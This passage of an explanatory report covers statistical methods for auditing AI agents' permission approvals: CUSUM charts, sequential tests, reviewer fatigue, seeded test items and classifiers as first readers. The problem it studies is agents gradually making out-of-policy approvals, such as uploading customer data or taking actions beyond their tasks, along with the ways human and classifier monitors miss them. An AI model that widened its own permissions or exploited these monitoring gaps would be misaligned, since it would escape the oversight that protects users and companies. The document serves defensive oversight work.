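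The last column counts only out-of-policy approvals beyond the 500 a month that the company started with. If the company takes a year instead of six months, it reads 3,500 fewer approvals, but its agents make about 6,400 more out-of-policy ones. If even a few of those are uploads of customer data, reading 900 approvals a month (15 hours at a minute each) seems worth the time. With 80% power, the company still has a one-in-five chance of seeing no clear trend at the end.

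If the rise is perfectly steady, an auditor could detect it by reading about 380 approvals in each of the first and last months and none in between. This would take 760 approvals instead of the 1,900 needed for a trend test, because the first and last months contribute most to the slope. But the auditor would learn nothing for most of the year, and would miss a rise that began in March and was gone by October.

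A trend test also works poorly for a sudden jump, such as one after a vendor changes a default setting. The fitted straight line would spread the jump over the whole year and make its cause harder to find, so the company should instead compare samples from before and after the change.

### Adding up the evidence with a CUSUM chart

The tests above deliver a verdict only when all the samples are in. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart updates its verdict after every approval. E. S. Page described the method in 1954 for industrial inspection, and hospitals now use it to monitor rare complications. The version for yes-or-no outcomes in Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, works for approvals too:

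1. The company chooses an acceptable deviation rate, say 1%, and a rate that it wants to detect, say 3%.
2. The sum starts at zero, and the reviewer reads randomly drawn approvals in the order in which the agents received them.
3. An out-of-policy approval adds ln(0.03/0.01) = 1.099 to the sum. A proper approval adds ln(0.97/0.99), which lowers the sum by 0.0204.
4. If the sum would fall below zero, it stays at zero.
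5. If the sum reaches a threshold, the chart gives an alarm and the company investigates.

The amounts reflect how strongly each result favours a 3% rate of out-of-policy approvals over a 1% rate. An out-of-policy approval is three times as likely at the higher rate, so it adds the logarithm of three. A proper approval is slightly less likely at the higher rate, so it subtracts a small amount, and about 54 proper approvals cancel one out-of-policy approval.

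At a true deviation rate of *p*, the average change per approval is 1.099*p* − 0.0204(1 − *p*). This is zero when *p* is about 1.8%. Below that rate, the sum tends to fall back to zero, and above it the sum tends to climb. The following invented run, with a threshold of 4, contains seven deviations among 255 approvals, a rate of 2.7%:

| Approval read | Result | Sum before | Sum after |
|---|---|---|---|
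| 1–39 | All proper | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | Out of policy | 0 | 1.10 |
| 41–129 | All proper | 1.10 | 0 |
| 130 | Out of policy | 0 | 1.10 |
| 165 | Out of policy | 0.40 | 1.50 |
| 190 | Out of policy | 1.01 | 2.11 |
| 220 | Out of policy | 1.52 | 2.62 |
| 240 | Out of policy | 2.23 | 3.33 |
| 255 | Out of policy | 3.04 | 4.14 (alarm) |

From approval 130 onwards, the table lists only the deviations, and all the approvals between them are proper. The last six deviations combined to trigger the chart's alarm because they came too close together for the proper approvals between them to offset their effect.

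With a threshold of 3, the alarm would have come 15 approvals earlier. But a lower threshold also produces more false alarms, as these approximate averages show:

| Threshold | Approvals read before a false alarm, if the rate stays at 1% | Approvals read before an alarm, if the rate is 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,500 | 180 |
| 4 | 7,600 | 260 |
| 5 | 21,000 | 330 |

Raising the threshold by one makes the average time between false alarms nearly three times as long and delays detection by only about 75 approvals. A company that reads 200 approvals a month and uses a threshold of 4 would have a false alarm about once every three years. It would detect a sudden rise to 3% in five or six weeks on average.

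The trade-off is less favourable when the two rates are closer together. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, applied a CUSUM chart to births at a hospital in Bristol, where 0.6% of first-time mothers had babies with a poor score on a standard health check. They tuned the chart to detect a rise to about 0.9%. Raising the threshold from 1.0 to 1.5 increased the average time to a false alarm from 1,730 births to 4,420, but also increased the average time to detection from 710 to 1,300. They chose the lower threshold because missing a rise is worse than investigating a false alarm in a hospital.

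Sibanda and Sibanda ran the chart on the births of 2005. It gave an alarm after 755 births to first-time mothers, with only seven poor scores among them, and another after 632 more. The rate of poor scores for the whole year was 0.81%, so the rise was probably real, but the chart was run on old records and nobody investigated the alarms at the time.

Reynolds and Stoumbos (1999) also found that a chart that adds up evidence item by item detects a changed proportion substantially faster than grouping items into samples and judging each sample separately. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, warn that combining surgical results over a period before testing them can delay the discovery of a problem. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) compared two charts on records of escalator faults and repairs. The CUSUM chart was past its alarm threshold by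 the 16th observation, while a chart that judged each observation separately never gave an alarm.

The hypothetical company's slow rise is harder to catch than a jump to 3%. Its deviation rate doesn't pass 1.8% until May, and before then the chart's sum tends to return to zero. With 200 approvals sampled a month, a sum that followed its average path from May would reach a threshold of 4 in August, when the rate is 2.75%. Many charts would give an alarm sooner, because a chance run of deviations would push the sum up. But if the alarm came at the end of August, the agents would already have made 3,500 extra out-of-policy approvals.

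The company could tune the chart to detect 2% instead of 3%. The sum would then start to climb once the deviation rate passed about 1.4%, which happens in March. But each deviation would add only 0.69, so the chart would respond more slowly to a sudden large rise. The company could easily run both charts, since they use the same reviewed approvals, but it would then have to allow for false alarms from either.

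### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

If the company instead runs an ordinary test every month, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Twelve independent tests have a 46% chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.95¹²). Tests that all use the same January sample are not independent, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5%. Checking more often raises the chance of a false alarm further. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who keeps checking an ordinary test as data arrive will eventually get a positive result even if nothing has changed.

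The simplest correction is to divide the 5% among the twelve tests, which allows each a false-alarm rate of about 0.4%. This keeps the total at or below 5% but nearly doubles the sample each test requires.

A sequential test is designed for repeated checks. Zhou and colleagues explain their version as a series of bets. Suppose an auditor starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the deviation rate is at most 1%. Every out-of-policy approval multiplies the money by 3, and every proper one by 0.97/0.99. If the rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97/0.99) = 1, so the bet is fair. In a fair game, a gambler who starts with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching $20. The auditor can therefore check the balance after every approval and report a rise when it reaches $20, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5% over the whole test.

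These are the same calculations as in the CUSUM chart, except that the chart adds logarithms and its sum never falls below zero. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, yet a CUSUM chart with a threshold of 3 gives a false alarm every 2,500 approvals on average. Each time the sum returns to zero, the auditor in effect starts betting again with a new dollar, so the sum has unlimited chances to reach the threshold.

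The pure bet is slow to detect a change that follows a long period of compliance. If the company complies well for 1,000 approvals, the auditor loses nearly all the money, and a later rise to 3% then takes about 930 approvals to detect, compared with about 230 for an auditor who starts afresh. For permissions that may widen at any time, a CUSUM chart is usually more practical. Zhou and colleagues also describe versions of their test that allow for a change partway through.

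The company can still control the CUSUM chart's false alarms over a fixed period. Hubig and colleagues simulate many sequences at the acceptable rate, record the highest sum in each, and choose the threshold that only 5% of these sums exceed. For a company that reads 2,400 approvals a year, accepts a rate of 1%, and wants to detect a rate of 3%, this threshold is about 5.8. With that threshold, the chart detects a true rate of 3% after an average of about 390 approvals.

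Sequential tests can also reduce the number of approvals a reviewer must read when the answer is clear. Telford found that they usually need about half as many items as a test with a fixed sample. In her missile example, a sequential test took about five firings on average, against nine for a fixed sample of similar reliability. She also describes a compromise in which the evaluator tests half the items first and tests the rest only if the first result is unclear. This may suit a company that reviews approvals in monthly batches.

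These methods are new to AI auditing. In April 2026, *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* noted that nobody had applied them to governance evidence. A month later, Zhou and colleagues reported that their tests could sometimes reach a conclusion about an AI system after as few as 20 observations. However, their auditor searches for a group of cases where the system does badly. This could help the company find one bad approval rule quickly, but as they acknowledge, a sample chosen this way can't show the average rate.

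### Approvals that come in clusters

The sample sizes so far assume independent approvals, but approvals from the same session or rule tend to resemble one another.

When an auditor reads *k* approvals from each cluster, and the verdicts within a cluster have a correlation of *ρ*, the required sample grows by a factor of

1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*.

The correlation is 0 if one verdict in a session doesn't help predict the others, and 1 if all verdicts in a session are the same. With ten approvals per session and a correlation of 0.5, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. A clean sample then needs about 1,645 approvals instead of 299, and telling 1% from 2% takes about 10,000 instead of 1,830.

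The auditor can avoid most of the sampling error caused by clustering by drawing single approvals from the whole month instead of complete sessions. But this gives a good estimate only for that month. To conclude that permissions are widening, the auditor also has to know how much the monthly total varies when nothing has changed, and clustering increases that variation.

Suppose the company has 500 out-of-policy approvals in January and 625 in February. If they occur independently, the difference between two such months typically varies by about 34 either way, so a rise of 125 is unlikely to be chance. If they come in clumps of ten, the difference typically varies by about 106, so the same rise could easily be chance. Reading all 50,000 approvals in both months wouldn't help, because the uncertainty comes from how many sessions happened to go wrong. This is another reason to judge a slow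 change over several months.

Clusters also affect a CUSUM chart. If the reviewer reads a whole session with ten out-of-policy approvals, the session adds 11 to the sum and sets off an alarm at any of the thresholds above. The company may well want to investigate that session, but the alarm is poor evidence of a lasting change. The company can count sessions instead of approvals too, or use a chart designed for correlated outcomes, such as the one in *A CUSUM chart for monitoring a proportion with autocorrelated binary observations* (Mousavi and Reynolds, 2009).

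### A changing mix of tasks

The company's deviation rate can rise even if no permission has widened. Suppose 0.5% of approvals are out of policy when agents write code and 3% when they handle customer data. In January, 80% of approvals come from coding, so the overall rate is 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 3% = 1%. By June, the company has given its agents more data work, and each kind of task accounts for half of the approvals. The overall rate is now 1.75%, although the rate for each kind of task hasn't changed. The company has more out-of-policy approvals to deal with, but it would waste time looking for a loosened rule.

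Hospitals have the same problem when they begin to treat sicker patients. *Risk adjusted EWMA control chart based on support vector machine* notes that a standard CUSUM chart may give an alarm because the patients, rather than the quality of surgery, have changed. The usual correction is to estimate each patient's risk in advance. In the heart-surgery data used by *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, the published equation predicts a 2.5% risk of death for a patient with a risk score of 0 and about 10.5% for one with a score of 20. The chart then counts a death less heavily if the patient was at high risk.

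For the hypothetical company, a chart designed to detect a tripling of the odds would lower the sum by about 0.010 for each proper coding approval and 0.058 for each proper data approval. A shift towards data work would then no longer raise the sum by itself.

If the company adjusts for task type and treats "posting to an outside website" as a type with a high expected deviation rate, the adjustment will hide the widening that began in April, when a new tool made such posts possible. It is safer to classify approvals by what the user asked for and to keep using the January categories.

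A simpler solution is to keep a separate chart for each kind of task, as Sibanda and Sibanda did for first-time mothers and other mothers. But each chart then receives fewer approvals and takes longer to detect a rise, and more charts mean more false alarms. If a company runs 50 charts, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm over the year, it should expect two or three false alarms even if nothing has changed.

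Small groups may be impossible to monitor this way. Hubig and colleagues considered a complication with a base rate of 1.25% at hospitals with only seven relevant patients a year. Such a hospital has a 92% chance of a year without the complication, and still has an 84% chance if the odds double. If an auditor samples only seven approvals a year under a rule, that rule would be just as hard to judge.

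### A baseline that was already too wide

All of these comparisons depend on the January figures, which may be inaccurate. A sample of 500 approvals at a true rate of 1% will usually contain between two and nine deviations, so the company might estimate its starting rate at anything from 0.4% to 1.8%. If it estimates 1.8% and sets up a CUSUM chart to detect a tripling of that rate, the sum will tend to climb only when the true rate passes 3.3%, which takes ten months. A large January sample is therefore worth reading even if the company plans to read only 200 approvals a month afterwards.

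An accurate January figure can still be a bad standard. Suppose 3% of the agents' automatic approvals already fell outside the agreed policy when monitoring began. A chart set up with 3% as the acceptable rate and 9% as the rate to detect will tend to climb only when the rate is above 5.5%. If the rate grows by 0.25 percentage points a month, reaching that level will take ten months. If it stays at 3%, the chart will probably never lead to an investigation.

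The company can avoid this by basing the chart on the rate it can tolerate instead of the rate it had in January. If it accepts 1%, a chart designed to detect 3% will raise an alarm after a few hundred approvals, whether the excess is new or has been there from the beginning. The company can still use the January sample to find out which.

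## Whether reviewers recognise an improper approval

The sample sizes calculated so far assume that a reviewer who reads an out-of-policy approval always identifies it as one. The probability that they do so is the recognition rate. No one seems to have published a measurement of it for people who audit agents' past approvals. The closest evidence comes from people who answer live permission prompts, review code written by agents, or look for rare dangers in hospitals and airports. Most of it suggests a rate well below 100%, but how far below depends heavily on the task.

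### Anthropic's experiment with paid testers

Anthropic's post announcing auto mode as a default also describes a controlled experiment. A research vendor recruited 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

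The testers rejected the command in 143 sessions (13.6%). Anthropic's permission classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers rejected only six that it allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
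| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

With this many testers, chance has little effect on the result. The 95% confidence interval for the human figure runs from about 11.5% to 15.7%.

Testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue among people supervising agents. The post doesn't report whether the dangerous prompt was placed at random. If it wasn't, the late group may contain more people who click quickly, because they get through more prompts.

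The experiment has several other weaknesses. Anthropic sells the classifier and published the comparison to justify making it the default. The post doesn't list the dangerous commands. It also doesn't report how often the testers and the classifier rejected harmless ones, which matters because a reviewer who rejects everything would score 100%. The testers had none of their own work at stake. A developer whose files are in danger may well look harder, although people who know they are being evaluated may also be more careful than usual.

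The main limitation for an audit is that the testers were answering live prompts, which interrupted a coding task they wanted to finish. An auditor has no such task, has the agreed policy at hand, and knows that the purpose is to find violations, all of which should raise the recognition rate. But an auditor also reads hundreds of commands in a row, often without knowing what the user was trying to do, and many policy violations look less alarming than a "clearly dangerous" command. The 13.6% is therefore a warning about what can happen, and a company shouldn't use it as an estimate for its own auditors.

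Anthropic also offers some evidence from real use. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This fits the experiment, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

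### What happens as reviewers gain experience

The experiment covers single sessions, but *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed reviewers for up to seven months. It covers 11,429 reviews of pull requests (proposed code changes that are reviewed before a project accepts them) from AI coding agents. The 400 reviewers had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests.

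Yu and colleagues sorted the reviews by how many the reviewer had already done and divided them into ten equal groups. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the changes in the earliest group and 42.4% in the latest. These rates are low because a review can also end with a comment or a request for changes. The share of reviews that requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The rise in approvals was smaller, from 30.1% to 36.8%, when they compared the first and second halves of each reviewer's history.

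Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, but they acknowledge that the code may have improved. The agents received updates during the period, and the study has no direct measure of code quality. Most of its evidence fits either explanation. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same months, which suggests that reviewers weren't becoming lenient in general, but this would also happen if only the agents' code got better. The drop in comments could mean that reviewers were paying less attention or that the code had fewer faults.

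The best argument for habituation is that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did. If better code were the whole explanation, the date should have mattered more. But experience and date rise together for any one reviewer, and half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, so the data can't separate the two very well. To settle the question, someone would have to mix changes with known faults into the reviewers' work and count how many each reviewer caught early and late in their time reviewing.

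Some developers do report paying less attention. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission prompts, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 47.7% said they read requests carefully. Salerno and colleagues think the 33.6% is probably too low, because people are reluctant to admit carelessness or don't notice it. But they recruited through personal contacts and social media, so their sample may not represent developers in general.

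In the same survey, 76.6% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which shows that inattention can be selective. Skimming routine prompts to save attention for deletions is sensible, but a developer who does this may miss a harmful action that looks routine, such as a Python script that uploads a customer list.

Besides fatigue, people may approve improper actions because they have too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information, for example by showing only `python3 setup.py` and not the script's code. Even an alert auditor has the same problem if the log contains only that line. The log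 should therefore store the script's contents at the time it ran, or at least record which files and addresses it touched.

### When people ask to decide case by case

Having people set rules in advance, when they can think calmly, might prevent careless approvals. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people with no professional background in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond those tasks.

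One group approved or refused every action. In another, a model let eight actions through and passed ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. The last group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

Participants who answered every prompt blocked 59.6% of the excessive actions, those with the model's help blocked 53.9%, and those who wrote rules blocked about 40%. After adjustment, the rule writers were 20.1 percentage points behind those who answered every prompt. Their gap with the model-assisted group was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

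The rules did little because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which sent most decisions back to them during the day. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. A company would therefore be mistaken to treat an "ask" setting as a limit on what agents can do.

The study doesn't show that fatigue caused these approvals. The day was short, and people who wrote rules saw fewer prompts than those who answered all 18. Some approvals could also have been deliberate. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which doesn't suggest they overlooked a danger. But participants approved 24 of the 56 excessive actions that they had said beforehand the assistant should never take. An auditor can't tell from a log whether someone who does this changed their mind or wasn't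 paying attention.

The participants who answered every prompt blocked improper actions at about four times the rate of Anthropic's testers. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language instead of showing a command, and the participants had no coding work to do. Seven of the 18 actions were also improper, while Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous prompt in a whole session. Research on visual search suggests that this difference in frequency matters a great deal.

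### Rare targets and repeated alerts

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, showed that people are worse at finding things that seldom appear. According to a summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, searchers missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the images and 30% when they appeared in 1%. The hypothetical company's out-of-policy approvals also start at 1% of the total.

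Particular kinds of violation are rarer still. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a search game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. At the hypothetical company, most violations might be undeclared software installations. A reviewer used to finding those could easily overlook an upload of customer data, which might occur once in a thousand approvals.

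Nobody knows how well these results apply to reading logs. A knife in an X-ray image is visible to anyone who looks at the right spot, but a reviewer has to work out what a command does. In simple searches, people miss some rare targets because they press "absent" too quickly, and they can correct many of these mistakes if given the chance. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) notes that this chance doesn't help in harder searches, which log review probably resembles.

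Hospitals have studied frequent alerts for longer than software companies have. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed more than 1.2 million reminders to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. It tested two explanations for why clinicians ignore alerts. The first is overload, which predicts that clinicians accept fewer alerts when they receive many at once or when many are uninformative. The second is desensitisation, which predicts that they respond less and less to the same alert over the months.

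The results supported overload as the explanation. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit. Acceptance fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders didn't decline over time. Desensitisation may still occur in some settings, since Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which the response rate to one alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

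Clinicians often have good reasons to override an alert, so accepting one isn't the same as being right. The study also compares clinicians with one another, and those who receive more reminders may differ in other ways. Still, it suggests an easy improvement for audits. If 40 of the 299 sampled approvals are the same `npm test` command in the same project, and the script behind the command didn't change, the reviewer can judge them together instead of reading 39 repeats. The statistics still count all 40 approvals.

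### How missed violations change the sample size

If a share *p* of approvals is out of policy and reviewers recognise a share *r* of those, a random draw produces a recognised violation with probability *p* × *r*. The formula for a clean sample then becomes

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p* × *r*).

At a deviation rate of 1% and a recognition rate of 13.6%, *p* × *r* is 0.00136, so the auditor needs about 2,200 approvals instead of 299. At one minute each, the work takes 37 hours instead of five. The table applies other figures from the research to the same deviation rate, as illustrations only:

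| Recognition rate | Source of the figure | Approvals needed for 95% confidence | Chance that 299 approvals reveal a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | The usual assumption | 299 | 95% |
| 89% | Anthropic's classifier | 340 | 93% |
| 70% | Searchers looking for targets in 1% of images | 430 | 88% |
| 17% | Anthropic's testers, early in a session | 1,760 | 40% |
| 13.6% | Anthropic's testers, all sessions | 2,200 | 33% |
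| 5% | Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts | 6,000 | 14% |

Small samples are almost meaningless when reviewers recognise few violations. If 5% of approvals are out of policy, a reviewer who recognises 13.6% of violations has a 66% chance of finding none in a sample of 60, so the company will usually pass. A reviewer who recognised every violation would have a 5% chance of finding none.

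Detecting a rise also requires reviewing more approvals, even if the recognition rate stays the same. To tell a deviation rate of 1% from 2%, an auditor needs about 13,600 approvals in each period instead of 1,830, because the reviewers will report only 0.136% and 0.272% of approvals as deviations.

A falling recognition rate is worse, since it can hide the rise altogether. Suppose the hypothetical company's deviation rate climbs from 1% to 4% over a year. If its reviewers recognise 17% of violations in January and 5% a year later, they will report rates of 0.17% and then 0.20%, and the company would conclude that almost nothing had changed. The reported rate could also rise faster than the true one, because violations become easier to spot as they become more common.

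### A model of a tiring reviewer

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, proposes a simple formula for how a reviewer's reliability falls over a long session. For the item at position *ℓ* in the queue, it is

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*)),

where *C* is the number of items that the reviewer can handle before tiring. With a capacity of 50, the reviewer recognises every violation among the first 50 items. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each item until it reaches 20% at the 90th, where it stays.

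Suppose one reviewer at the hypothetical company reads 299 approvals in a row at a deviation rate of 1%. The chance of catching at least one violation is one minus the product of (1 − 0.01 × *r*(*ℓ*)) over all 299 positions, or about 69%. This is equivalent to reading 115 approvals with full attention. If the company splits the same 299 approvals into six batches of up to 50 and gives each batch to a fresh reviewer, the chance is 95%. One reviewer working without a break would have to read about 1,220 approvals to reach the same chance.

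Turan chose the slope and floor of this model curve himself rather than fitting them to data from real people. He also calls the model optimistic, because real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh. Based on Anthropic's figures, such mistakes could matter more than fatigue. If fresh reviewers recognise only 17% of violations, splitting the sample into batches gives the company a 40% chance of catching one. That is well above the 14% for reviewers who recognise 5%, but far from 95%.

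Turan uses the curve to simulate a system that decides which of an agent's actions to send to a person. With a capacity of 50, sending every action let through 39% of the dangerous ones, while sending 72% of the actions let through 22%. The result follows directly from the assumption that harmless items use up attention. If reviewers do tire, an auditor should read the riskiest approvals first, whatever the exact shape of the curve. This doesn't mean the auditor should read fewer approvals, since each extra one still adds a small chance of finding something.

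### Seeded test items

A company can measure its own reviewers' recognition rate instead of relying on one measured elsewhere. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends adding made-up failures and known bad outputs to the items that people review, then counting how many they catch. It also suggests having someone judge real past cases with plenty of time, then comparing those judgements with what reviewers decide on the same cases under their normal workload.

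Airports already do something similar. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds images of guns or explosives to X-rays of real luggage. Screeners learn at once when they have spotted a fake, and those whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to take more training.

The hypothetical company can also use seeded items to correct the deviation rate. Suppose that reviewers read 1,000 real approvals mixed with 100 seeded violations. They catch 50 of the seeded violations and report five violations among the real approvals. Their recognition rate is about 50%, so the real approvals probably contain about ten violations, a deviation rate of 1% instead of the apparent 0.5%. Because the reviewers found only five real violations, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.3% and 2.3%, even if the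 50% were exact.

If reviewers catch 14 of 100 seeds, the 95% confidence interval for their recognition rate runs from about 9% to 22%. The company could use a few seeds every month and pool the results, but it would then take longer to notice a decline in reviewers' attention.

Seeding also changes the behaviour it measures. In the example, violations make up 10% of what the reviewers see instead of 1%, and people find common targets more easily. The 50% is therefore probably higher than the same reviewers would achieve without seeds. This does no harm, and may even help, as long as the company keeps the seeds in every batch. If it tests reviewers in one month and removes the seeds in the next, it can't apply the first month's figure to the second.

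Becker and colleagues tested the benefit directly. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among similar shapes. When the researchers added 50 extra displays that always contained a T and told students afterwards where it was, the students found more of the rare targets in the ordinary displays, without more false alarms. But a second experiment with two kinds of target showed that the benefit for each kind depended on how often that kind appeared in the extra displays.

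Using only one kind of seed, or planted improper approval, is a serious problem for an audit meant to detect new kinds of widening. If every seed is a suspicious `git push`, reviewers will get better at noticing suspicious pushes, and the measured recognition rate will be high, but it will be little evidence of whether they would notice the posting tool that appeared in April. The company should draw seeds from every clause of the agreed policy and add new ones when agents get new tools. It should also report the recognition rate for each clause, since an average could hide a clause that reviewers nearly always miss.

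Other experiments found less benefit. Chen and Howe compared frequent test items with the Australian practice of having two people read each breast scan. The test items raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In their second experiment, which used more realistic images, searchers found more targets but also raised more false alarms, so they may only have become more willing to say "yes". Chen and Howe concluded they couldn't recommend a clinical trial. False alarms matter less in an audit than in breast screening, because a wrongly flagged approval takes only a few minutes to check, while a wrongly flagged scan leads to more tests and an anxious patient.

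### Smaller batches, rotation and second readers

Smaller batches are the natural response to fatigue within a session. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* advises companies to set a maximum review load for each reviewer and level of risk. The number is hard to choose, because Turan's 50 is an assumption and Anthropic's figures show only that testers were worse by the time they had seen 50 prompts. It is also unclear how long a break reviewers need to recover. A company that seeds its batches could find out by comparing how many seeds reviewers catch near the start and end of each batch.

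Rotating reviewers is meant to counter fatigue that builds up over months. Yu and colleagues suggest that no single reviewer should handle too many of an agent's changes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends rotation together with training in recognising fatigue. Neither paper tests whether rotation works. If people miss violations mainly because violations are rare, a new reviewer will miss them too. A new reviewer may also lack the local knowledge to judge an approval, such as whether the company uses a particular supplier.

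Rotation can also distort the trend. If a strict reviewer reads the January sample and a lenient one reads December's, the reported deviation rate may fall while the true rate rises. The company can check for this by giving both reviewers the same set of seeded items, or by having December's reviewer judge part of the January sample.

Yu and colleagues also propose flagging long runs of approvals by one reviewer. This makes sense for pull requests, where reviewers approve fewer than half. It would work poorly in an audit, because at a deviation rate of 1%, even a perfect reviewer has a 37% chance of passing 100 approvals in a row.

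A second reader is slightly more useful reading different approvals than reading the same ones as the first. If two readers each recognise 13.6% of violations and their mistakes are independent, between them they will recognise about 25%. The company then needs about 1,180 approvals instead of 2,200, but two people have to read each one, which brings the total to 2,360 readings.

Two reviewers' mistakes probably aren't independent. Chen and Howe cite research by Wolfe and colleagues in which a target missed by one searcher was often missed by the other, although Becker and colleagues note that another study found a benefit from a second searcher. Two developers who think `python scripts/summary.py` is harmless will both pass it. Second readers are more useful for checking approvals that someone has already flagged, where they can remove false alarms and settle disagreements about the policy.

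### A classifier as first reader

A permission classifier doesn't tire, and it can read all 50,000 approvals every month. If it flags the suspicious ones, people can concentrate on those. Suppose that it catches 89% of violations, as in Anthropic's experiment, and wrongly flags 0.4% of proper approvals, as in Anthropic's earlier test on its staff's real actions. These figures come from different tests, so the combination is only an illustration:

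| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of policy | 445 | 55 | 500 |
| Proper | 198 | 49,302 | 49,500 |
| Total | 643 | 49,357 | 50,000 |

On paper, this is by far the best response. Reviewers would have 643 approvals to read, about 69% of them real violations, so targets would no longer be rare. The company would find most of its violations in the month they happened.

The 89% is probably too optimistic for an audit, however. In auto mode, the approvals in the log are actions the classifier has already allowed, so running the same classifier again will mostly repeat its earlier decisions. The company needs a different model for the audit, or at least different instructions that include the agreed policy and the organisation's own records. Even a different language model may have the same blind spots.

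Language models also struggle with difficult cases. Turan had one score 125 actions that he had chosen largely because they were ambiguous or deceptive. The system could catch every dangerous action only by also sending nearly all the safe ones to a person. Many policy violations are also ambiguous or deceptive. For example, a model would find it no easier than a person to decide whether an error message containing a customer's name counts as company data.

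The company also has to audit the classifier, which is a harder version of the original problem. In the illustration, 55 violations remain among 49,357 unflagged approvals, a rate of about 0.11%. A perfect reviewer would have to read about 2,700 of these approvals to have a 95% chance of finding at least one violation, and a reviewer who recognises 13.6% of violations would have to read nearly 20,000. Reviewers may recognise even fewer of these violations, because people can miss the same ones that a classifier misses. In Anthropic's experiment, testers rejected only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, or about 5%.

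Seeded items are more practical for auditing the classifier than for auditing people. The company can easily give it hundreds, and if it judges each approval separately, the extra violations won't affect its other judgments, whereas they would change how often a person expects to see one. As with people, the test covers only the kinds of violation that someone thought to include. The company should therefore also have people slowly read a small random sample of unflagged approvals, along with the script and the user's request. The sample can't show precisely how often the classifier misses violations, but it may reveal a type that the classifier never flags.

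Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who rely on automation lose, over time, the skills they need to supervise it. A reviewer who sees only what the classifier has flagged gets practice in confirming obvious violations but none in finding hidden ones. Reading some unflagged approvals every month would help reviewers keep that skill.

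## Whether a digest helps people notice gradual widening

A reviewer can recognise every improper approval and still miss that permissions are gradually widening. If the hypothetical company's reviewers find an improper Python upload in March and an improper post to an outside website in May, each looks like an isolated fault unless someone connects the two. A digest is supposed to make such connections easier to notice.

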